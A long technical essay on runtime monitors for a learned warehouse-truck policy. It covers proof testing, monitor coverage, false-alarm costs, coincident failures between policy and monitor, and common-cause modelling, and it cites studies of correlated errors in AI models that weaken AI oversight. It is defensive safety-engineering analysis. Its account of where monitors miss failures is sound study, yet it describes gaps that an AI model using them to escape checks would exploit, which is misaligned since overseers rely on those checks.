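Periodic tests can also be incomplete. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives the example of canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, which a full test would destroy. Other components cannot be tested while the plant is running. Aviation engineers also allow for incomplete tests. PTC's *Figure D15*, a help page for fault-tree software, reproduces an example from the aviation guideline ARP4761 in which a monitor detects 90% of a circuit's failures and checks on the monitor verify only 95% of its operation.

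Suppose the truck's 1,000-hour test finds 90% of silent failures, and the other 10% stay hidden until an overhaul at 20,000 hours. The first group adds 9 × 10⁻⁴ to q and the second adds 2 × 10⁻³. The monitor is then out of order almost three times as often as in the simple calculation, and the permissible λ drops to 3.9 × 10⁻⁶.

### When demands are frequent

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* restricts the rτ/2 rule to devices that face at most one demand a year and at most two demands per test. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* gives an example outside those limits. If a device fails once in 25 years, is tested yearly and faces 100 demands a year, multiplying the demand rate by q makes it appear to allow two accidents a year.

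King replaces the product with a formula that works for rare and frequent demands alike, where D is the demand rate:

accident rate = r[1 − e^(−Dτ/2)]

This is almost equal to D × rτ/2 when demands are rare and to r when they are frequent. In King's case study, a pressure-relief function on an oil and gas plant faces 22 demands a year. Multiplication would limit failures to 0.23% of demands. The correct formula allows up to one failure in 20 years, which a cheaper device can achieve.

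More frequent testing is a poor solution. Lundteigen and colleagues calculate that the valve function in their flare system would need 1.8 tests between demands. If the tolerable accident rate were ten times lower, it would need 18, or 36 tests a year with two demands a year and 359 with twenty. They consider this unrealistic, partly because the tests would wear out the equipment, and suggest counting successful responses to real demands as tests.

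The truck's policy issues unsafe commands so rarely that about 220 test intervals pass between them, and multiplication is accurate. For a much worse policy, the rate of unstopped unsafe commands would be:

λ(1 − k) + r[1 − e^(−kλτ/2)]

With a λ of 0.01 per hour, the second term is 2 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of what multiplication gives. This reduction barely helps, because the first term is 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the truck's whole risk target.

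Counting real responses as tests could work well on the truck. Its monitor also stops the truck when someone merely walks too close, and each such stop shows that the scanner, the logic and the brake relay are working. A broken monitor produces no such stops, so someone has to notice their absence. If a truck normally stops this way every shift, a full day without a stop could prompt a test.

### Late alarms and failed fallbacks

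A danger that the monitor detects after the last moment to brake counts as a miss in k. A truck travelling at 2 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs one metre to stop, and every tenth of a second of delay adds 20 centimetres. Suppose the monitor eventually detects 99.8% of unsafe commands, but detects 0.8% of all unsafe commands too late. Its coverage is then 0.99, and the ceiling on the growth of λ is 100 instead of 500.

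*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) examines how often a monitor has to check a vehicle's level of risk. At the lowest level, the monitor can get the risk wrong at two checks in a row, for example because of a distance-sensor error, before the vehicle breaks its safe-distance rule. At the next level it can be wrong once, and at the level above that it has to be right every time. If the checks are too far apart, the monitor can miss the change from one level to the next and switch to the trusted controller too late. More frequent checks allow an occasional error but require a faster monitor. The interval also has to suit every speed and acceleration the vehicle can reach.

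The response to an alarm can fail too. If the fallback fails with probability f after the monitor has triggered it, the rate of harm becomes:

λ[1 − k(1 − q)(1 − f)]

For the truck, f is the one-in-a-million chance that the brakes fail, which is already counted in another budget. A machine whose fallback has to steer it to safety might have an f of 0.01, which would cut the growth in λ from a factor of 91 to 48. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) handles this risk separately. It assumes that engineers certified the fallback at design time, and puts an upper bound on the probability that the certificate does not hold. The bound applies whichever controller proposes the actions, so replacing the policy does not change it.

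### What coverage depends on

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, define coverage as the probability that a checker flags an output, given that the output is wrong. They illustrate it with a program that calculates the sine of x and a checker that raises an alarm if the result is above 1 or much larger than x. If a faulty version of the program returns 1.2 when x is 1.5, the checker catches the error every time. If another faulty version returns 0.5 for the same x, the output is also wrong but the checker raises no alarm, so its coverage is 1 for the first program and 0 for the second.

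Coverage therefore depends on the combination of monitor, policy and workplace, and can change after developers retrain the policy. The truck's monitor could have a coverage of 0.99 for a policy that drives too fast past aisle ends, but far lower coverage for a policy that clips people's feet when it turns.

Coverage is also hard to measure by waiting for real failures. To demonstrate a coverage of 0.99 with 95% confidence, the monitor would have to catch 299 unsafe commands in a row. At the permissible λ, the fleet of 1,000 trucks would take 13 years to produce that many. Engineers have to create failures instead, by simulating rare situations, corrupting sensor data or inserting faults. Popov and Strigini warn that the results apply to real operation only if the inserted faults are representative of those that occur there.

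### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Most measurements of monitors for learned components concern perception, such as recognising objects in images. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced three measures for comparing them. Let S(x) be how safely things go after input x, and M(x) how much useful work the machine does. Averaged over all inputs, with p(x) as the probability of each, the measures are:

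Safety gain = Σ p(x) · [S(x) with monitor − S(x) without monitor]

Residual hazard = Σ p(x) · [S(x) with perfect perception − S(x) with monitor]

Availability cost = Σ p(x) · [M(x) without monitor − M(x) with monitor]

In the simplest version, every wrong output counts as equally dangerous. Safety gain is then the fraction of all inputs on which the monitor rejects a wrong output, residual hazard is the fraction on which it accepts one, and availability cost is the fraction on which it rejects a correct one. Coverage is safety gain divided by the sum of safety gain and residual hazard.

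Counting errors this way can make a monitor look better than it is. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars while smoke, sun glare or some other fault degrades the camera image. The monitor looked for poor contrast and for objects that appeared implausibly suddenly, and stopped the car if it found either. Measured per image, the safety gain was 0.187 and the residual hazard 0.060, so coverage was 76%, and the availability cost was only 0.065. Guerin and colleagues then counted accidents and found that 15% of the runs ended in one without the monitor, and that the monitor prevented half of these. The availability cost rose to 0.8, because one false alarm was enough to end a run.

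The gap was wider for a drone choosing an emergency landing site. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when Guerin and colleagues scored each candidate site separately, but only about a third when they scored the site the drone finally chose. Rejecting a good site can be dangerous if the others are worse. The k in the credit formula has to be measured the second way, because λ and B are rates of harmful events, not wrong images.

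### Three monitors on a runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to a neural network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. On 20.2% of the test images, the network made an error, which meant that it missed the runway, marked something else or drew its box too inaccurately.

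The first of the study's three monitors uses position and attitude to check that the aircraft is within the approach path for which the engineers designed the network. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges with those of the training images. The third examines values from the network's last layer before the output and rejects a detection if they fall outside the ranges typical of correct detections.

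| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% |
| Conditions and statistics | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% |
| Conditions and internal values | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% |
| Statistics and internal values | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% |
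| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain nearly matches the sum of their separate gains. This overstates the gain from the full set, which is about three quarters of the sum. The combined coverage of 48% is close to the 51% that three unrelated monitors would reach.

With 48% coverage, the permissible λ would less than double. The three monitors also reject 39% of the images that the network gets right, and Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use. But an aircraft takes many images during a landing, and one misplaced box need not lead to a dangerous manoeuvre, so these figures are weak evidence of how many bad landings the monitors would prevent.

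In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the test images with changes in brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three levels, which raised the network's error rate to between 24% and 82%. On the noisiest images, the image-statistics monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes this extreme case, in which the monitor is so strict that the network behind it is perfectly safe but useless.

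The same monitor caught only 16% of the errors under a medium level of frosted blur. The internal-values monitor, which reduced availability the least on ordinary images, caught 6% of the errors on the noisiest ones. It relies on the network's calculations, which the noise had also disturbed.

### Monitors for control policies

Several groups evaluated monitors for robot control policies in 2026. Most worked with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A failure in these experiments usually means an unfinished task, such as a dropped block, rather than an injury. The results therefore indicate how well monitors can recognise a policy's mistakes, but none is a value of k for unsafe commands.

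*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on two such policies in simulation. One simple monitor, which raises an alarm when the robot's gripper has made no progress for some time, detected 88% of one policy's failures and 52% of the other's. However, every failed run in the study reached the time limit of 220 steps, so a monitor could do well just by flagging long runs. When the test used only the early part of each run, the monitor's score for telling failures from successes dropped from 0.979 to 0.637, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

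They also tested whether the alarms came in time by restarting the simulation from many points in each failed run. For the policy with the 88% detection rate, only 14 of 66 failures contained a point from which the policy could continue and still succeed at least half the time. The median position of the last such point was step 44, while the monitor's average alarm came at step 133. A scripted recovery, in which the robot pauses, puts down what it is holding and backs away, raised the number of recoverable failures to 33 and moved the last chance to step 64. On other policies, the same script made recovery less likely. The best moment for an alarm therefore depends on what the robot does next. The truck has an advantage because it only has to stop.

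*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared about ten monitors and found a trade-off between accuracy and early warning. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the fraction of failures detected and the fraction of successes left alone. On one policy, the most accurate monitor scored 0.81 but took 81% of the run to raise its alarm, counting a missed failure as 100%. The paper's own monitor, which predicts the result of an action before the robot takes it, scored 0.77 and needed only 33% of the run. On another policy, the highest balanced accuracy was 0.87. A monitor with that score would have to raise false alarms on 24% of successful runs to reach a coverage of 0.99.

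Monitors improve somewhat if they keep learning after deployment. In simulations reported in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a monitor that kept learning raised an alarm before the time the task's fastest successful run took in 48% of failed runs, compared with 39% for one that had stopped learning. Such an alarm may still come too late for recovery. The monitor that kept learning also gave fewer early false alarms. It needs about 2 milliseconds per decision on a small onboard computer. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a hierarchy of detectors, some watching for erratic movements and others for lack of progress, led to earlier and more reliable intervention than any single detector.

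The results also depend on what a monitor can observe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) inserted faults into the missions of a simulated vehicle under a learned controller. A shield that watched only for local driving risks detected none of them. A monitor that also checked whether each command suited the mission detected 89% and raised the rate of successful missions from 28% to 75%. With only 36 runs per method, the margin of error on the detection rate extends from 79% to 99%. In the credit formula, λ could rise by a factor of up to 5 with k = 0.79 and up to 100 with k = 0.99, so an experiment of this size could not settle how large the policy's share should be.

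### The cost of false alarms

Developers usually set a monitor's alarm threshold by choosing a tolerable rate of false alarms, and a more sensitive setting raises both coverage and false alarms. The actual rate does not always match the chosen one. In experiments by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, with a target of 5%, the actual rate was about 7% for the monitor that checks for progress and 26.5% for one that reads the policy's internal values. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* reports no false-alarm rate for its real robot, because five calibration runs were too few to set a threshold for a 10% rate.

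Some newer methods put a mathematical limit on the false-alarm rate. They monitor a certificate, a function that should keep certain properties for as long as the system stays safe. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) limits the probability that a monitor raises any alarm during a run if the certificate is valid. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for systems with random behaviour, but relies on experiments to assess the accuracy of the alarms. These guarantees cannot give a value of k, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy them.

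Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms a robot can tolerate if every alarm makes it stop and restart the task. They assumed a restart costs ten times as much as a normal successful run. A detector that recognised every failure at the very first step would save money only if it interrupted fewer than 2.0–3.3% of successful runs. For the monitor that looks for progress, the limit was 1.0% on one policy and 0.45% on the other, far below its actual rate of 7%. No monitor demonstrably reduced costs on the two stronger policies, but one did on a weaker policy that failed in 34% of runs.

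In that calculation, a missed failure only wastes time, but the truck's monitor prevents injuries, which changes the result. Suppose it stops the truck needlessly at one aisle end in 1,000, or once every 100 hours. The fleet would make 50,000 needless stops a year to catch 23 unsafe commands, or about 2,200 stops for each injury prevented. If a stop takes two minutes, preventing an injury takes 73 hours of truck time, which is well worth it.

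A monitor like the combined one on the runway detector would stop the truck needlessly much more often. If it rejected 39% of safe situations, it would do so at about four aisle ends an hour. The warehouse would lose much of the benefit of having a truck, and its staff would have a strong incentive to switch the monitor off, which would reduce the monitor's coverage to zero.

### Failures in tests and failures in use

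A coverage of 0.99 in tests is an average over the failures in those tests. Suppose 90% of the truck's test failures involve people standing or walking and 10% involve people crouching. If the monitor recognises 99.9% of the first group and 91% of the second, its average coverage is 0.99. In a warehouse where staff pick goods from floor level, half of the policy's unsafe commands might involve people crouching. Coverage would then fall to about 0.95, and the permissible λ would fall from 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, without any change to the monitor. The policy would also issue unsafe commands more often there, which would raise λ while lower coverage reduced its limit.

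*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) expresses this problem as a formula. It bounds the probability that a monitor misses a failure by the sum of three terms: an error level that the designer chooses; 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples; and the distance between the distributions of failures in calibration and in use. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. With an error level of 0.005, 199 calibration examples and a distance of zero, the bound is 1%. A distance of 0.05 raises the bound to 6% and reduces the guaranteed growth in λ from a factor of 100 to about 17.

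More calibration data shrinks the second term but not the third, which engineers cannot calculate without knowing which failures will occur in use. They can measure coverage separately for each kind of situation and weight the results by how often they expect each kind to occur. Few monitors support this directly. *CUBICS* (2026) observes that monitors typically report whether the machine has violated a constraint, but not the probability of failure under current conditions, and that those conditions may be uncertain.

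For the truck, the engineers could set λ for the least favourable mix of situations they consider realistic, and compare that mix with a log of the monitor's interventions. They could use the log to check whether a growing share of the stopped commands involved crouching people. The log would not include commands the monitor missed, so the engineers would also need to collect reports of near misses from people who work beside the trucks.

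## Why separate channels fail on the same situations

Suppose two teams that never speak to each other build the truck's policy and its monitor, and each channel fails in one situation in 1,000. Both channels will generally fail together more often than the one situation in a million you get by multiplying those rates. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that this happens because some situations are harder to handle than others. If the policy has just failed, the situation is probably a hard one, so the monitor is more likely than usual to fail as well.

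### How difficulty varies

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) formalized this argument in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagine all the programs that developers might write for a task. The difficulty of situation x, written θ(x), is the fraction of those programs that would fail in it. For a learned controller, developers could train many policies from different random starting points, and θ(x) would be the fraction that fail in x.

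Independent development means that the two channels are separate random draws from this population. In any given situation, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all situations, weighted by how often each one arises, gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the probability that a single channel fails, so (E[θ])² is the result of multiplying two channels' failure probabilities. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs between situations. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every situation is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee prove that independently developed channels fail independently only in that case.

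For example, suppose one aisle end in 100 is hard because pallets hide most of a person's body. Each channel fails at a tenth of the hard aisle ends and never anywhere else:

E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴

The policy and the monitor fail together a hundred times as often as the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying their separate failure rates. The policy fails only at hard aisle ends, which are 1% of all aisle ends. When it fails, the monitor is therefore also dealing with a hard aisle end, and its chance of failing rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

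The size of this effect depends on how concentrated the failures are. In every row of the table, each channel fails with probability 10⁻³.

| Hard situations | Difficulty θ of the hard ones | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10⁻³ |

In the last row, every possible program fails in the same rare situations, so a second channel is useless.

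Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) stress in *Modelling software design diversity* that these figures are averages over all the pairs developers might have built. A particular policy and monitor could each fail at a tenth of the hard aisle ends and have no failures in common, or they could fail at exactly the same ones. The probability that both fail would be zero in the first case and 10⁻³ in the second. Engineers cannot use the model to determine which pair they have. The model also needs values of θ, which in ordinary software would require many separately written versions of the same program.

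For the truck, the effect lowers the monitor's coverage, k. Suppose the engineers test the monitor on people in general and find that it misses one in 1,000, so that k is 0.999. With a q of 10⁻³, the permissible λ would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. But if the policy issues unsafe commands only in hard situations, where the monitor misses one person in ten, k is really 0.9 and the permissible λ is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the engineers would have given the policy a share fifty times too large.

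Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could represent all this variation between inputs, and the same doubt applies to the beta factor.

### Channels built by different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to channels that developers build by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, because a situation that is hard for one method may be easy for another. For methods A and B:

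P(both fail) = E[θA] · E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both methods. If the situations that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose a camera-based channel misses a tenth of people in dim aisles, and a laser-based channel misses a tenth of people lying below its beam. One aisle end in 100 is dim, and one in 100 has somebody on the floor. If these conditions never occur together, the channels never fail together and the covariance is −10⁻⁶. If the conditions are unrelated, one aisle end in 10,000 has both, and the probability of a joint failure is 10⁻⁶, the product of the two channels' failure rates. If the dim aisles are the ones under repair, where fitters lie on the floor to reach cables,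 the covariance is positive.

If two channels each fail with probability 10⁻³ and their failures are independent, both fail together with probability 10⁻⁶. Negative covariance can lower that figure by at most 10⁻⁶, because a probability can't fall below zero, while positive covariance can raise it by almost 10⁻³. Engineers who wrongly assume independence can therefore underestimate the risk of joint failure by far more than they can overestimate it.

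Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller did find a negative correlation in data from one experiment with deliberately inserted errors, but the later review calls that case rather contrived.

Using different methods still helps on average. Since (θA − θB)² is never negative, the channels in a mixed pair fail together no more often than the average of a pair built entirely by method A and a pair built entirely by method B. However, they can fail together more often than the channels in the better of those two pairs. If method B is much less reliable, its channels may fail in so many situations that they also fail in most of those where A's channels fail, and the designers would do better to use A twice.

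### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority result. Its supporters expected these versions to rarely fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a program they trusted.

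Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times, and on two of those tests eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. The excess was 100.51 standard deviations (the z-statistic), and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

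Programmers working far apart still wrote versions that failed on the same tests. One version from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a version from California failed on all of them too. If the two versions had failed independently, they would probably not have had even one failed test in common.

Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle they form, which is 0° or 180° if they do. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed on every test that the second did. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more versions.

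The results started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several former students. They objected that the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small. They also pointed to a six-version experiment at UCLA, where only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

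Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their versions had failed less often than any UCLA version with a published failure rate. They also argued that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. In a NASA experiment with 20 versions, a team that included one of the critics had used a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence. The critics had not tested their own versions for independence, so their objections did little to weaken the result. It is less clear how far the result extends to large programs written by professional teams, and Knight and Leveson made no claim about that.

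Knight and Leveson also never claimed that extra versions were useless. A single version failed on 0.0007 of the tests on average, while a majority vote among three versions failed on 0.00004, about a 17-fold improvement. In the NASA experiment, the same kind of voting reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002. But Littlewood and colleagues note that some of Knight and Leveson's trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular system.

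How good these results look depends on the measure. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes dividing the improvement a majority vote delivers by the improvement expected if failures were independent. For Knight and Leveson's average failure rates, this ratio is about 94%. But trios of independent versions would have failed at a rate of about 0.000001, and the real trios failed roughly 40 times as often. Only the second comparison matters for a safety calculation, because the risk target limits how many failures remain.

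### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 23 language models in five agent systems and had them write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those also passed a million further tests.

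Two or more versions failed together on 429 tests, when 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently. Changing the agent, model or programming language did not remove the overlap. Of the 146 pairs in different programming languages where both versions had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. The most common fault came from a requirement to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

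A majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very poor version that failed on 10,469 tests. Voting did little to reduce failures caused by the shared fault. At the 95th percentile, single versions failed on 429 tests and trios on 419, because at least two versions in each of those trios made the same mistake.

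An experiment can detect this kind of dependence only if joint failures are common enough to count. In the example with hard aisle ends, 100,000 tests would produce about ten joint failures, compared with 0.1 if the failures were independent. But the truck's budget allows only one unstopped unsafe command in 20 million hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates.

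### What a policy and its monitor can share

The students shared little beyond a specification. A learned policy and its monitor may share much more, particularly if the monitor is also a neural network.

The most obvious shared component is a sensor. If both channels use the same laser scanner, dirt on its window can hide a person from both. A fault in the software that processes the sensor's signals can do the same. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor method of removing spikes from the readings of the aircraft's angle to the airflow. Airbus uses diverse software in its flight controls, but this step had no diverse backup.

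Separate sensors can still share faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults that give objects the wrong position while every sensor appears to be working, and software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the vehicle combines it. On the truck, a knock might bend a bracket that holds both the camera and the monitor's scanner. Both channels would place a person half a metre to one side of the truck's path, and because they agreed, the error would look like a reliable measurement.

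Channels trained on the same data can share its gaps. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides data preparation into collection, the addition of artificial examples, preprocessing (which includes labelling) and analysis. Two teams could start with the same recordings and make different choices at every later step. If nobody in those recordings crouches beside a pallet, neither channel learns to recognise a person who does.

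Errors in shared labels are harder to notice. Suppose the recordings do include crouching people, but the annotators mistook them for stock. Both networks would learn to ignore crouching people. If the engineers test with the same labels, they will count these errors as correct answers, and both channels will appear more reliable than they are.

Developers often start with a pretrained model, a network already trained on a large, general dataset, and adapt it to their task. If both channels start from the same model, they inherit its blind spots. For instance, the model might barely distinguish an orange safety vest from orange shelving. Further training on separate warehouse images would correct this only if those images included enough people in orange vests in front of orange shelves.

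A policy and a monitor trained in the same simulator can both learn its physics errors. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a neural monitor on simulated examples to predict whether a robot can still stop safely. If the truck's developers trained both a monitor like this and the policy in a simulator whose floor had too much grip, then on a dusty floor the policy would drive too fast, and the monitor would overestimate the brakes and trigger too late.

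Channels built from the same specification can fail together if it is wrong or ambiguous. Suppose it states that nobody enters a certain aisle while trucks are running. The policy's developers may let the truck speed up there, and the monitor's developers may switch off detection to avoid false alarms. Both channels would then fail when a cleaner walks in, even though each implements the specification correctly. In the coding-agent experiment, Ron and colleagues traced some coincident failures to an ambiguity about how to measure an angle.

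Both channels operate in the same conditions, even if their designers share nothing. Fog in a cold store can obscure a camera's view and scatter a laser beam. A monitor that reads the policy's internal values is especially vulnerable to these shared conditions, as was the one on the runway detector when the images were noisy.

Testing can also make channels more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. If engineers test the policy and monitor on the same situations and correct every failure, each channel improves, but the remaining failures of both channels are all in situations the tests left out.

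### Coincident errors in neural networks

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how often neural networks make the same errors, including both missed objects and false detections, on images from a driving simulator. A single network from the widely used YOLO family of object detectors was wrong on 19.4% of objects. When the same network processed images from five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart, all five results were wrong on 9.7%. Five different networks using one camera were all wrong on 4.4%.

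Their results for pairs of networks show how much the architecture, or internal design, of the networks matters. The two networks' error rates add up to the rate at which both are wrong plus the rate at which at least one is wrong. This total sets an upper limit on how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent.

| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Most that independence allows |
|---|---|---|
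| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |

Replacing one of the two related YOLO networks with FCOS, which has a different architecture, almost halves the joint errors, but they are still at least 2.6 times as common as they would be if the networks failed independently. FCOS and SSD had the fewest joint errors of all 21 pairs, although SSD was the least accurate of the five networks that Nagao and Machida scored individually. The most accurate monitor is therefore not always the best one to pair with a policy.

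The comparison between cameras and networks is less informative. Nagao and Machida judged every camera by the objects visible from the central one, so the outer cameras did poorly partly because they had a different view. All the images came from one simulated town, and an error rate of 19.4% is far too high for a safety case. In much better networks, hard situations might make up a larger share of the remaining errors, which would raise the overlap.

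Research on language models suggests that separate systems do fail on the same situations. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend. Switching to a different architecture, Mamba, did not appear to be enough to make the mistakes less similar.

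*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if they chose at random. The rate was about 7 percentage points higher if the models came from the same company, and about 8 points higher if they had the same architecture. Both differences are small compared with the 29-point gap between the observed rate and chance, so buying the monitor from a different supplier would probably remove only a small part of the overlap in errors. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers.

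*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three models from different companies, over 568 questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the correlation comes from the events themselves, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. This would raise the correlation for people too, but the human figures come from other studies with different questions, so the size of the effect may be different.

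Shared errors can make a majority vote worse than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one. Eckhardt and Lee's model shows how this can happen, because in it voting increases the risk in situations where most channels fail. If θ, the probability that a channel fails in a given situation, is 0.7, a vote among three channels fails with probability 0.78.

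The truck doesn't need a vote. It can stop whenever either channel detects a person, although a false alarm from either will also stop it. These language-model results are only indirect evidence about the truck, because they come from exam-style questions and forecasts. Also, two models that give different wrong answers would still both have failed as safety channels.

Using different kinds of sensors reduces another source of shared failures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* considers independence a reasonable assumption for isolated environmental conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera while a radar still measures distance. Littlewood and colleagues caution that different physical measurements reduce shared sensor failures but do not guarantee that the software behind the sensors will make different mistakes.

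For the truck, a camera and a laser scanner would help in dim aisles and in front of orange shelving. They would not help with a person completely hidden behind a pallet, because neither light nor a laser beam passes through it. The engineers could instead mount a sensor at the end of the aisle, with a clear view of the person, or make the truck slow down wherever pallets block its view.

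## Putting common causes into the calculation

The truck's fault tree multiplied the rate of unsafe commands by the probability that the monitor fails to intervene. This is correct only if the two failures are independent, and they may not be if the controller and monitor share sensors, training data or specifications. Engineers correct the calculation by adding the shared cause to the tree.

### One event that defeats both channels

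Let S be an event that makes the policy issue an unsafe command and also keeps the monitor from reacting to it, such as a knock to the bracket that holds both their sensors. The analyst adds S as an alternative to each channel's own failure, and the algebra works as it did for the brakes:

(C + S) · (M + S) = C · M + S

The cut set C · M still needs two failures, but S causes a collision by itself.

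Stamatelatos and colleagues show the effect of common causes with three redundant components that each fail with probability 10⁻³. If the components fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻⁹. If 1% of each component's failures have a cause that disables all three, the common cause alone adds 10⁻⁵ to that probability, which is 10,000 times as much. If the share is 0.1%, it adds 10⁻⁶.

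S should include only causes that the tree does not already show. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes a plant where several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. An investigation found that the valves were all powered by one hydraulic unit, and that a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. As a shared component, the hydraulic unit should ideally have its own event in the tree, as the truck's brakes do. Including its failures in S as well would count them twice.

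### The beta factor

Engineers rarely know the rate of S directly, so they often estimate it as a fraction of a channel's failures. This fraction is the beta factor, β. For two identical channels that each fail on demand with probability q, the beta-factor model gives:

P(both fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

The first term is the probability of a common-cause failure, and the second is the probability that two separate failures coincide. Adding channels raises the exponent in the second term but doesn't change the first. The table shows the probability that all the truck's monitors are out of order at once, for several identical monitors that each have a q of 10⁻³.

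| Monitors | Independent failures | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
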